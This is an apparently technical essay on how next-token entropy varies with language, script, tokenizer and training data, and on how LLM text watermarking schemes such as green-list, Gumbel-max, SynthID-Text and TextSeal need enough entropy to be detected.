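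Entropy per token depends on how the tokenizer splits long words and on how predictable their endings are. *Productivity and Predictability for Measuring Morphological Complexity* (Gutierrez-Vasques and Mijangos) treats the number of word forms and the difficulty of predicting them as separate measures. Irregular forms are harder to predict, but a language can have many forms that all follow simple rules. In such a language, a tokenizer that cuts words into stems and endings will produce many low-entropy tokens.

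### Word order

Lithuanian writers can arrange subject, verb and object more freely than English writers, because case endings show who did what to whom. *Interactions Among Morphology, Word Order, and Syntactic Directionality*, a study of 55 languages, found the freest order in Lithuanian, with Kurmanji, Wolof, Slovak and Czech also near the top. The Celtic and Indo-Aryan languages were among the more rigid.

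Free word order gives the writer a choice, so it raises entropy both per token and per sentence. A subject, a verb and an object have six possible orders, which adds at most 2.6 bits per clause, or 0.2 bits per token in a clause of 13 tokens. The actual increase should be lower, since writers prefer some orders to others and often pick the one that fits the previous sentence.

In *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families* (2011), Montemurro and Zanette measured how much word order reduces entropy. They compared the entropy of 7,077 texts in eight languages, including Chinese, Finnish, Sumerian and Old Egyptian, with the entropy of the same words in random order. The entropy of the original texts ranged from 3.5 bits per word in Sumerian to 7.1 in Finnish, with English at 5.7, but shuffling the words always raised it by 3.0 to 3.6 bits. A follow-up, *Complexity and universality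 in the long-range order of words* (2015), gives an average difference of 3.56 bits, and the two entropies that Bentz and colleagues reported also differ by about 3 bits.

Free word order may still have an effect, even though this difference is nearly constant. Shuffling a text breaks up its grammar and set phrases, and scatters words that belong to one topic. The difference of about 3 bits therefore includes all the information that the surrounding words give about a word, and a change of 0.2 bits due to freer order could easily go unnoticed.

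Languages may also trade off word order against word structure. *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure* (2016) compared translations of six books of the New Testament and found that languages that convey more information through one tend to convey less through the other. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues, describes the evidence on word order in language modeling as mixed. A language's basic word order does not reliably predict how well models perform on it.

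### Synonyms

Having several words for the same thing gives a model more ways to express the same meaning. In principle this raises entropy per token and per sentence, but how much depends on how evenly the model uses the words. Four equally likely synonyms add 2 bits each time the model chooses among them. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, they add only 0.24 bits. Context usually makes the probabilities more uneven, because synonyms tend to differ in tone or go with different words. A synonym that appears in dictionaries but hardly ever in other text adds almost nothing.

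It is also hard to say which languages have more synonyms. Researchers can count them in wordnets, databases that group words with the same meaning, but the size of a wordnet depends on how much work people have put into it, so a language with a rich vocabulary may have a small one. Work on the English wordnet began in the 1980s, and some others started as translations of it.

The closest evidence in the survey by Shani and colleagues concerns lexical diversity, the number of different words in a text and how evenly writers use them. It predicts how hard a language is for models, but much of the effect disappears when researchers control for tokenization and the amount of training data. Lexical diversity also covers all the different words in a text, whether or not any of them are synonyms. The survey also cites work in which model output was less diverse than human writing, so a model may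 leave much of a language's vocabulary unused.

No study appears to have tested whether larger sets of synonyms raise next-token entropy. A test would need to compare the probabilities that a model gives to synonyms in translations of the same sentences, since the number of entries in a wordnet depends partly on how complete that wordnet is.

### Writing systems

A script mainly affects how many characters and bytes a sentence needs. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. One written unit in Hindi may combine a consonant with several marks, and the consonant and each mark take three bytes apiece. Shani and colleagues call the resulting difference in length for the same content a "byte premium".

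Comparing the entropy of languages per byte or per character is misleading. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, trained models with a billion parameters on five languages and measured how well they predicted human-written web text. With a common type of tokenizer, the average surprise was 0.81 bits per byte for English, 0.89 for Turkish, 0.90 for Spanish, 0.94 for German and 1.25 for Chinese. Chinese characters take about three bytes each, so Chinese has about 3.7 bits per character, more than four times the English figure. But a Chinese sentence has far fewer characters than its English translation, so the totals per sentence may be close.

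Turkish has slightly lower entropy per letter than Spanish here, although its entropy per word was higher in the gigaword corpora. Turkish words are long, so their entropy is spread over more letters. The web texts were not translations of each other, so small differences between the languages may come from the content.

A script can also add a little real choice. Arabic and Hebrew writers may include or omit vowel marks, and Chinese has simplified and traditional characters. Writers normally stick to one convention, so the choice between simplified and traditional characters adds at most 1 bit to a whole text, because the model can infer the convention from what it has already written. The script therefore has little effect on entropy per sentence. Its effect on entropy per token can be large, but depends on the tokenizer.

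### Tokenizers

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from sequences that are frequent in a training corpus. If the corpus is mostly English, the tokenizer stores common English words as single tokens but splits words in other languages into pieces. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle et al., 2026) tested four OpenAI tokenizers on web text in eight languages. For English, German, French and Spanish, all four produced about as many tokens per character as the XLM-RoBERTa tokenizer, which was made for more than 100 languages. For Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most produced several times more, but the newest, o200k_base, came much closer to XLM-RoBERTa.

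Splitting a sentence into more tokens lowers the entropy per token but leaves the total almost unchanged, as in the example with 40 bits. For instance, if a tokenizer splits a common Chinese character into its three bytes, the character's entropy is spread over three tokens, and the first byte can take only six values.

The choice of tokenizer also affects entropy per token within one language. Yavuz and colleagues trained English models on the same corpus with different tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The tokenizers included byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging frequent pairs, and UnigramLM, which starts with a large vocabulary and removes the less useful tokens. Average surprise per byte was almost the same, at 0.779 bits with byte-pair encoding and 0.787 with UnigramLM, a difference of 1%. But tokens covered 4.89 bytes on average with byte-pair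 encoding and only 4.12 with UnigramLM, so average surprise per token was about 3.8 and 3.2 bits, a difference of 17%.

The total depends slightly on the tokenizer. A model may learn a language less well if the tokenizer splits its words in awkward places. The model can also sometimes write the same string as different token sequences, which adds a little entropy that isn't visible in the text.

Erdogan and colleagues also found that training a tokenizer on more English text raises the entropy of tokens without context but lowers their entropy given the preceding tokens. As the training text grew from about a thousand to 100 million characters, the entropy without context rose from roughly 7 to 10.5 bits, while the entropy given the three or four preceding tokens fell from about 1 bit to nearly zero. The fall is probably exaggerated, because most sequences of four or five tokens occur only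 once in a test text of 10 million characters, a problem that also affected Scharringhausen's n-gram counts. By comparison, the surprise of neural models on similar text is over 3 bits per token.

### Training data

A model trained on little text in a language has less basis for ruling out tokens. If its probabilities reflect that lack of data, its distributions will be flatter, and entropy will rise both per token and per sentence. Redko and colleagues proposed the same explanation for why code in TVM IR has higher entropy than code in CUDA, which is more common. But a poorly trained model can also assign high probability to the wrong tokens, so low entropy does not show that a model predicts the language well.

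Most studies of this question measure how well models predict human text. Differences in the amount of training data explain much of what researchers once attributed to grammar. According to Shani and colleagues, a 2018 study of 21 languages found worse predictions for languages with many word forms. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), Arnett and Bergen confirmed that models do worse on languages like Turkish than on languages like English, and tested three explanations. They found no evidence that performance depends on whether tokens match the meaningful parts of words, but some evidence that it depends on overall tokenization quality. The gap shrank most when the training sets were the same size after correcting for the byte premium. They conclude that word formation does not make a language inherently harder for a model to learn.

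Yavuz and colleagues' models show a similar effect within English. A model trained only on English had an average surprise of 0.78 bits per byte, compared with 0.81 for a model of the same size whose training data was half English. The tokenizers also differed, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

Languages may still differ when the amount of data is the same. In *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, Koplenig and Wolfer (2023) measured how quickly models improve as they see more text. In their main test, they divided 5,000 Bible verses in each of 504 languages into ten parts. They trained a model on one part, then on two, and so on up to nine, and each time measured the average number of bits it needed to predict a verse in the tenth part. If the number kept falling steeply as they added text, they counted the language as hard to learn. They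 repeated the test with 15,000 verses in 138 languages.

Languages with more speakers tended to be harder to learn. In one analysis, which accounted for family relationships between languages, the number of speakers typically explained about 8% of the variation in the larger set of languages and 22% in the smaller one. Bits per verse are a good unit for comparing languages because a verse has the same content in each. But Koplenig and Wolfer used them to measure the speed of learning, which is different from the entropy that remains once a model has learned the language. Their largest model also had only about 6.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models people use today.

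In a companion study, *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023) estimated entropy by training a simple model on more than 6,500 documents in 2,069 languages. Languages with high entropy in one collection of texts tended to have high entropy in others, and languages with more speakers tended to have higher entropy. Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, suggests that watermarks may therefore be harder to detect in languages with fewer speakers, but he did not test this. The inference is uncertain because a large model's entropy in such a language also depends on the model's training data and tokenizer.

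### One model in five languages

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured the next-token distributions of a large model directly. He gave Qwen-2.5 32B, an instruction-tuned model, Wikipedia prompts in five languages and recorded the distribution at every position in 2,400 outputs of about 500 tokens each. His measure, entropic deviation, compares the entropy H with the highest entropy possible for a vocabulary of V tokens:

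ED = 1 − H / log V

It is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token is certain. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is 17.2 bits. The table converts his results to bits.

| Language | Entropic deviation | Implied entropy (bits per token) | Tokens per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.329 | 11.5 | 0.221 |
| Japanese | 0.388 | 10.5 | 0.747 |
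| Chinese | 0.395 | 10.4 | 0.750 |
| Polish | 0.401 | 10.3 | 0.352 |
| Arabic | 0.408 | 10.2 | 0.413 |

English had the highest entropy and Arabic the lowest. Hryszko argues that this order comes from the languages themselves, because he found no relationship between the deviation and fertility. He reports a rank correlation of 0.10, although the figures in the table give 0.20. Neither value is strong evidence for or against a relationship, because with five languages only a perfect rank correlation would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

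The test also measures fertility per character, which is a poor choice for comparing scripts. Chinese has more than three times as many tokens per character as English, but if a Chinese translation has a third as many characters as the English original, it needs only 13% more tokens. Among English, Polish and Arabic, whose letters mostly stand for single sounds, the languages with more tokens per character have lower entropy per token, as expected if higher fertility lowers entropy. Three languages could easily fall into that order by chance, but the result is no reason to dismiss fertility.

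Hryszko also argues that English and Polish differ even though they share the same 104,969 Latin-script tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. But the tokenizer splits Polish into smaller pieces, using 59% more tokens per character than for English, presumably because more of the shared tokens are whole words in English than in Polish.

The scale is a more basic problem. An entropy of 11.5 bits per token is equivalent to choosing among about 3,000 equally likely tokens at every step. Li and colleagues measured 2.34 nats, or 3.4 bits, for a much smaller model from the same family. The English models of Yavuz and colleagues had an average surprise of about 3.8 bits per token, and a token drawn without context from their test text had an entropy of 11.1 bits. Qwen would therefore have been less certain of the next token than a model that ignores the preceding text. At 0.221 tokens per character, 11.5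 bits per token is also about 2.5 bits per character. In an experiment described in *Information Theory and Language*, 683 people guessing the next character of English texts reached about 1.4 bits per character.

The spread of the values suggests that the distributions were recorded incorrectly, though the published results do not prove it. Within an output, the deviation had an average standard deviation of 0.44 across the transformer models Hryszko tested. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of about 0.33 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.47, and it gets close to that only if nearly all its values are near 0 or 1. About a third of the positions would then have one almost certain token, while at most of the others all 152,000 tokens would be about equally likely, so a model that drew its tokens from such distributions would write gibberish.

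If there was such a fault, the differences between languages may reflect how often it occurred in each one. The statistical significance of the ranking does not rule this out, because a systematic error can also produce highly significant differences. Hryszko also used only one model for this comparison, in a compressed version. His ranking is therefore weak evidence that English leaves a model more choice per token than Arabic does, and no evidence about which language has more entropy per sentence.

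## How a watermark turns entropy into a detectable signal

Differences in entropy between kinds of text and between languages matter for watermarks because a watermark can only affect choices that the model leaves open. Software needs a random number to draw a token. A watermarking system uses numbers that look random but depend on a secret key, so anyone with the key can compute them again. The detector recomputes the numbers for a given text and checks whether the tokens fit them better than chance would explain. If the model was certain of every token, the numbers had no influence on the text, so the detector cannot find a watermark.

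Dathathri and colleagues divide a watermarking system into three parts. A seed generator hashes the key together with the last few tokens (four in their experiments) to produce a seed for the next token. A sampling algorithm uses the seed to choose that token, and a scoring function measures how well a finished text fits its seeds. The seeds depend only on the key and the text, so the detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. However, without the model it cannot identify which tokens had any entropy.

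The three designs below choose and score tokens differently, and each responds to a different kind of entropy. The examples use the three distributions introduced earlier: the near-certain one (one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01), the four-way tie, and the long tail (one token at 0.5 and 500 at 0.001).

### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the seed at each step to split the vocabulary randomly into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list. The method then adds a constant bias δ to the logit of every green token before the softmax. With δ = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4.

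The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, G. In an unwatermarked text of T tokens, about γT should be green, so the score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text has about 100 green tokens by chance and needs 129 to pass the threshold of z = 4. About 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would pass it.

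The bias hardly changes how often the model picks a near-certain token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9999 and is red, while all the others are green. A bias of 2 lowers its odds from 9,999 to 1 to about 1,353 to 1, so the model still picks it 99.93% of the time. Such a token is therefore green or red by chance, as it is in human writing. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the near-certain distribution gives a green token 55% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the four-way tie.

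Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that forbids red tokens altogether. It produces a signal even where there is no real choice of token, but it lowers the quality of the text. For example, it would rule out "Obama" after "Barack" half the time.

To predict the number of green tokens, they define spike entropy:

S = Σ p_k / (1 + m p_k)

The constant m, the modulus, depends on γ and δ and is 0.76 for the settings above. Dividing by 1 + m p_k shrinks large probabilities much more than small ones, so S is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. It has no unit, and at this modulus it ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to just under 1. With α = e^δ, the expected number of green tokens is at least

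γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

which here is 0.88 × T × S. When every token is certain, this comes to exactly half the tokens, the same as chance.

Spike entropy is 0.59 for the near-certain distribution, 0.84 for the tie and 0.86 for the long tail. The long tail has almost three times the Shannon entropy of the tie but gives only slightly more green tokens (83% versus 81%). When there are a few good candidates, some are probably green, so hundreds more add little.

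Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the prediction on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each. OPT-1.3B, a small base model, generated them from the openings of news articles. The average spike entropy was 0.807, which implies an average of at least 142 green tokens per text. The actual average was 159.5, and the detector found 98.4% of the texts. When they left out the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, it found all the remaining texts. The texts it missed were typically copies or near copies of human writing that the model had memorised. Instruction-tuned models have much less entropy than base models, so the same settings would probably detect a smaller share of a modern chatbot's texts.

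### Gumbel-max sampling

The bias changes what a model writes. Under the near-certain distribution, the top token's probability falls from 0.97 to about 0.94 when averaged over random green lists, so unlikely tokens appear about twice as often as they should. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a design in 2022 that avoids this. It is distortion-free: averaged over keys, each token keeps exactly its original probability. (Cryptographers ask for more, namely that nobody without the key can find any difference with a feasible amount of computation.)

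The seed gives every token v in the vocabulary a number R_v between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9 and token B has 0.1. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.35, so A wins. If B's number is 0.95, B scores 0.60 and wins. An unlikely token can win only with a number close to 1.

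*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule preserves the probabilities. Choosing the largest R_v^(1/p_v) is the same as choosing the smallest −ln(R_v)/p_v. If R_v is uniformly random, this value behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of p_v. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates sum to 1, so token v is chosen with probability p_v.

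The detector looks up the number R for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − R), which are large when R is close to 1. In unwatermarked text, R is independent of the token, and each score has a mean and variance of 1. In watermarked text, the mean score of a token with probability p is the harmonic number of 1/p. When 1/p is a whole number, this is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to the term p. The mean score is 1 when p is 1, 1.5 when p is 0.5, 2.08 when p is 0.25 and 5.19 when p is 0.01.

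The harmonic number of 1/p is never less than 1 + 0.645 ln(1/p), where 0.645 is π²/6 − 1. Averaged over the possible tokens, ln(1/p) is the Shannon entropy h in nats, so

mean score per token ≥ 1 + 0.645h

Fernandez and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which −p ln p for the chosen token replaces h. The stronger version guarantees a mean of at least 1.11 for the near-certain distribution, 1.89 for the tie and 3.45 for the long tail, but the actual means are higher, at 1.14, 2.08 and 4.49. Gumbel-max therefore benefits from the rare tokens in the long tail, which hardly help the green list.

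### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. With m layers, the algorithm draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, often including many copies of the same token. The seed gives each token a value of 0 or 1 for each layer. In each layer, the algorithm pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher value for that layer advances, with ties decided at random. The winner of the final becomes the next token. The detector averages the values over all layers and tokens, and the expected average for unwatermarked text is 0.5.

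Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers, which would require more than a billion candidates per token. There is no need to draw them, because the software can compute the effect of each layer on the probabilities. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula

new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − q)

where g(x) is the token's value and q is the total probability of the tokens with value 1. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and only one has the value 1, its probability rises to 0.75 and the other's falls to 0.25. The opposite assignment of values is equally likely, so the change averages out over keys.

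The strength of one layer depends on collision entropy. Two candidates are the same token with probability C, the collision probability. The winner then has the value 1 half the time, since the pairing offers no choice. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner has the value 1 unless both have 0, which is three times out of four. The mean value is therefore

0.5C + 0.75(1 − C) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − C)

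and C is 2 to the power −H₂, where H₂ is the collision entropy in bits. The mean is 0.515 for the near-certain distribution. It is about 0.687 for both the tie and the long tail, which have the same collision entropy, so the long tail's extra Shannon entropy adds nothing to the first layer.

Each layer also leaves less entropy for the next. In the example with two equally likely tokens, C starts at 0.5. Half the time the tokens have different values and C rises to 0.625, and half the time it stays at 0.5, so the average after one layer is 0.5625. The mean value therefore falls from 0.625 in the first layer to 0.609 in the second. Feng and colleagues explain that the expected collision probability rises with every layer unless one token is already certain. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends the result to every distortion-free watermark built from layers and to a broad class of entropies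 that includes Shannon entropy. It also proposes making each layer weaker, and reports that this improved detection and robustness when there were many layers.

Early layers carry the strongest signal, but *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that a score giving them more weight performs about as well as a plain average, especially at high temperatures.

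### How much text a detector needs

To compare the designs, we can measure the signal as the average amount the watermark raises the score per token, divided by the standard deviation of the score for one unwatermarked token.

| Next-token distribution | Green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2) | Gumbel-max | SynthID-Text, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| Four-way tie | 0.620 | 1.083 | 0.375 |
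| Long tail | 0.668 | 3.493 | 0.375 |

Over T tokens, a signal of d per token adds up to dT, while the random variation grows only with √T. If the total score of unwatermarked text follows a normal distribution, one text in a thousand exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations. The expected score of a watermarked text reaches this threshold when dT = 3.09√T, which gives

T = (3.09 / d)²

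If every token had the near-certain distribution, detection would take about 1,000 tokens with the green list, 460 with Gumbel-max and 11,000 with one tournament layer. Thirty equally strong layers would reduce the 11,000 to about 370, but later layers are weaker, so the actual number is higher than 370.

For Gumbel-max, the bound on the mean score allows us to use the entropy directly. Replacing d with 0.645h gives

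T = (3.09 / 0.645h)²

This is about 23 tokens at 1 nat per token and 2,300 at 0.1 nats, so text with a tenth of the entropy must be a hundred times as long. For the instruction-tuned models that Yang and colleagues measured, the formula gives about 38 tokens for stories (0.77 nats) and 380 for answers to science questions (0.25 nats).

At these lengths, the expected score only just reaches the threshold, so roughly half of watermarked texts fall below it and go undetected. To detect 95% of them, the expected score must be 1.64 standard deviations above the threshold, if watermarked scores vary as much as unwatermarked ones. That takes about 54 tokens at 1 nat and 5,400 at 0.1 nats.

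The normal approximation is also poor for short texts. Even without a watermark, a single token occasionally gets a very large Gumbel-max score, so the true threshold is higher than the approximation gives. Fernandez and colleagues show that the total score of unwatermarked text follows a gamma distribution exactly. With the threshold from that distribution, the expected score at 1 nat passes after 32 tokens instead of 23. At 0.1 nats, the number of tokens needed rises by only about 4%.

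Repetition is a more serious problem. The same context and token always produce the same score, so scores in repetitive text are not independent, and a phrase that happens to score well can add to the total each time it appears. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors with ten keys on 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia passages and found far more false positives than the normal approximation predicts. For one ordinary passage with many repeated tokens, the green-list test gave a probability of 10⁻²¹ that such a high score would occur by chance. Using exact tests and counting each combination of context and token only once removed nearly all of the excess false positives. T in the formula is then the number of distinct combinations, which can be much smaller than the length of the text.

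The calculation also assumes that nobody has edited the text and that entropy is constant. Each edit changes the seeds of the tokens that follow. When Fernandez and colleagues replaced about 30% of the tokens at random, the detection rate for Gumbel-max at temperature 1 fell from 71% to 6% with seeds based on the four previous tokens, and from 66% to 20% with seeds based on one. Variation in entropy within a text matters less for the expected score, because the bound depends only on the average. But some texts have a much lower average than others, and the detector is more likely to miss those, as the green-list experiment showed.

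### How much better a detector could do

The squared entropy in the formula is not a law of nature. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, prove that the best possible distortion-free watermark and test need a number of tokens proportional to

ln(1/h) / h

when h is small. Lowering the entropy from 0.1 to 0.01 nats then multiplies the length by 20 instead of 100. The result leaves out constant factors, so it does not give a token count. It also assumes that all tokens come independently from the same distribution, which is not true of language.

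The test Huang and colleagues tried requires the model and the prompt. For Llama-2-7B-chat, with a false positive rate below 2%, it needed an average of 15 tokens at temperature 1 and 60.5 at temperature 0.3, compared with 93 and 890 for Gumbel-max. They also prove that a scheme exists whose detector achieves the same scaling without the model, but they don't construct it.

*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that much of the gap comes from how the detector scores Gumbel-max. The paper first proves a lower bound on the text length needed by any distortion-free scheme that works token by token, even if the detector knows the model. Keeping both false positives and misses below a rate δ (here an error rate, not the green-list bias) requires at least ln(1/4δ)/h tokens. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 5.5 tokens at 1 nat and 55 at 0.1 nats, far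 below the 2,300 calculated above.

When entropy is low, much of the evidence comes from the occasional unlikely token. Such a token wins only if its R is very close to 1, but the logarithm makes the score rise slowly as R approaches 1. Lattimore replaces the score with 1/√(1 − R), up to a maximum. Without the maximum, a watermarked token with a probability of 0.01 would score 17.7 on average, compared with 2 for an unwatermarked token. Under the original score, the averages are 5.2 and 1. If every token has the same small chance of being an unlikely one, the required length under the new score grows roughly with 1/h instead of 1/h². Lattimore argues that neither Aaronson's score nor the SynthID-Text average can achieve this, because very large values of either are too rare.

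The entropy of real text is often concentrated in a small fraction β of tokens that are close to coin flips, while most tokens are certain. The new score still needs a length proportional to 1/β² because it doesn't distinguish these tokens from the rest. A detector that could identify them, for example by weighting tokens by their estimated entropy, would need only about 1/β. In Lattimore's brief tests, the new score beat the old one on artificial examples but did slightly worse on real language. The better scaling therefore shows what is possible, but the formula with h² is still the more realistic guide to the standard detector.

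### Temperature

A higher temperature gives a distortion-free watermark more entropy to use. In the four-token example from earlier, the entropy is 0.48 nats at T = 0.5, 0.96 at T = 1 and 1.23 at T = 2. By the Gumbel-max formula, detection then takes about 100, 25 and 15 tokens respectively, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of tokens needed.

Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect with Guanaco-7B, an instruction-tuned model, on 1,000 prompts and with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With seeds based on four tokens, Gumbel-max detection rose steadily with temperature:

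| Temperature | Texts detected |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 71% |
| 1.1 | 80% |

A green-list watermark can instead become easier to detect as the temperature falls. In the benchmark results that Huang and colleagues reproduce, detection needed 136 tokens at temperature 1, 77 at 0.7 and 63 at 0.3. It worked even at temperature 0, where no distortion-free watermark can, because the bias can change which token ranks first. A likely reason for the trend is that the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature. A bias of 2 then becomes 4 at a temperature of 0.5, which makes it stronger relative to the randomness of sampling.

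A higher temperature can also reduce answer quality, even without a watermark. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new distortion-free watermark with Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks. When the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, average accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3% without the watermark and from 70.6% to 69.1% with it, so most of the loss came from the temperature.

Top-p sampling can cancel the benefit. At p = 0.9, it removes all the entropy of the near-certain distribution, so the distortion-free designs get no signal from that distribution.

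### One key, one text

With a fixed key, Gumbel-max gives the same answer every time a user enters the same prompt. The numbers R depend only on the key and the preceding tokens, and the software always picks the token with the highest value, so the first token is the same each time. The second step then has the same context, so it also gives the same token, and so on to the end. This happens even though the model's next-token distributions have as much entropy as before. Gumbel-max is distortion-free only on average over keys.

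The same mechanism can make a single text loop. If the last few tokens repeat an earlier sequence, the watermark's pseudorandom numbers repeat too, and the model may choose the same continuation again. Dathathri and colleagues prevent this with repeated context masking, which applies the watermark only the first time a context occurs and otherwise samples normally. But masking within each text doesn't vary the answers to a repeated prompt. For that, the system must also remember contexts from earlier answers, which leaves more tokens unwatermarked and weakens the signal.

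SynthID-Text gives more varied answers because, as *MirrorMark* (2026) notes, its choice is still random when the prompt and key are fixed. After one layer, the probabilities of two equally likely tokens become no more uneven than 0.75 and 0.25. Each further layer makes the outcome more predictable for a given key, which improves detection but reduces variety.

TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, keeps the Gumbel-max rule but uses two keys. At each step, the software makes a truly random choice between them, picking the second with probability α (0.1 by default). Any given text can therefore continue with at most two different tokens, one for each key. Once two answers differ, their later contexts and seeds differ as well.

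Two answers to the same prompt use the same key at a given step with probability

(1 − α)² + α²

which is 0.82 for α = 0.1. They can diverge only in the other 18% of cases, and only if the two keys select different tokens. Averaged over keys, the chance of diverging at a given step is about 13.5% for the four-way tie and 1% for the near-certain distribution. Ordinary sampling would give 75% and 6%. TextSeal therefore restores only part of the variety at each step, and answers with little entropy may stay identical for a long time.

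The detector doesn't know which key produced which token, so it computes the score s₁ under the first key and s₂ under the second and combines them:

s = (1 − α)s₁ + αs₂

Only the key that chose the token contributes a signal, because the token's number under the other key is unrelated to the choice. The average signal is therefore (1 − α)² + α² times the single-key signal. The variance of the combined score shrinks by the same factor, which makes up for part of the loss. The length formula then gives a required text 1/((1 − α)² + α²) times as long. With α = 0.1, this is 22% more text, or about 28 tokens instead of 23 at 1 nat. With α = 0.5, it is twice as much. Since (1 − α)² + α² is also the probability that two answers share a key, lowering that probability to make answers more varied proportionally increases the text needed for detection.

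Sander and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-27B to compare this method with other ways of restoring variety. Leaving some tokens unwatermarked based on their entropy worked slightly better when strong detection was the priority. They chose two keys partly because this suits speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or corrects them. The proposals use one key and the corrections use the other.

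Experiments have given conflicting results on which distortion-free design is easier to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text more detectable than Gumbel-max on Gemma and Mistral models, with the largest advantage at low temperatures. Sander and colleagues found TextSeal more detectable than SynthID-Text at every level of variety they compared. But they gave SynthID-Text between 2 and 20 layers instead of the usual 30, and scored it with a plain average while weighting TextSeal's tokens by entropy. Their result therefore depends on the detector as well as the watermark, and doesn't show which sampling rule produces a stronger signal from the same entropy.

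## How little entropy a provably undetectable watermark needs

Anyone can notice Gumbel-max sampling by entering the same prompt twice, because the answer repeats. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that nobody can feasibly notice without the key, whatever prompts they choose. They have also proved how much entropy a text needs for the detector to almost certainly find the watermark.

### Undetectability

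*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines undetectability with a test. A tester has access to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version. The tester may send any prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The larger the security parameter, λ, the more computation the watermark must withstand and the smaller the advantage must be.

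Being distortion-free is a much weaker property than undetectability, because it concerns only one token or one text at a time. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model writes n random binary digits. A watermarking system picks n random digits once, keeps them as its key and returns them in answer to every request. Any single answer has exactly the same distribution as the model's own output, but anyone who makes a second request can detect the watermark because the digits repeat.

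A watermark can be undetectable only to someone with limited computing power. Christ and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited computing power could collect a moderate number of answers, try every possible key and find one that flags many watermarked answers but few ordinary ones. Their scheme assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

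### Empirical entropy

Suppose a model always answers "Paris" to a certain prompt. That answer can't carry an undetectable watermark. The watermarked model must also answer "Paris", since any other answer would reveal the watermark. But a detector that flags "Paris" would also flag it when anyone else writes it, which violates soundness, the requirement that text written without the key almost never triggers the detector.

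The same problem affects any text with little empirical entropy, which is the total surprise of the text the model actually wrote. If a text has at most t bits, its probability is at least 2 to the power −t, so there can be at most 2ᵗ such texts. Christ and colleagues show that an attacker can estimate the probability of each one by sending the prompt enough times. A watermark in these texts must change some of those probabilities, so the attacker will find it. The number of requests needed grows exponentially with t, and at 40 bits it is at least on the order of a trillion. By the averages given earlier, a story from an instruction-tuned model reaches 40 bits after about 36 tokens, and GPU code from gpt-oss-120b after about 480.

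These theorems guarantee detection only for individual texts with enough empirical entropy. Requiring high Shannon entropy across the model's answers would not be enough, because rare random outputs can make that entropy high even if nearly all outputs are the same, as with Trevisan and Roch's source of zeros. Christ and colleagues describe such a model, in which most answers are empty and so cannot carry a watermark. The detector can't generally check whether a text has enough empirical entropy, because it doesn't have the prompt.

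### Using the text as a seed

Christ and colleagues first describe a simple scheme. The model writes a whole answer, and if the answer's empirical entropy is at most 6λ bits, the software returns it unchanged. Otherwise the software generates new answers until one has more than 6λ bits of empirical entropy and a keyed function of that answer returns b zeros. The detector applies the same function to a text and checks for the zeros. With b = 10, generating a watermarked answer takes about a thousand extra answers on average, and one in 1,024 unwatermarked texts triggers the detector. Any edit changes the function's output, which almost always removes the watermark.

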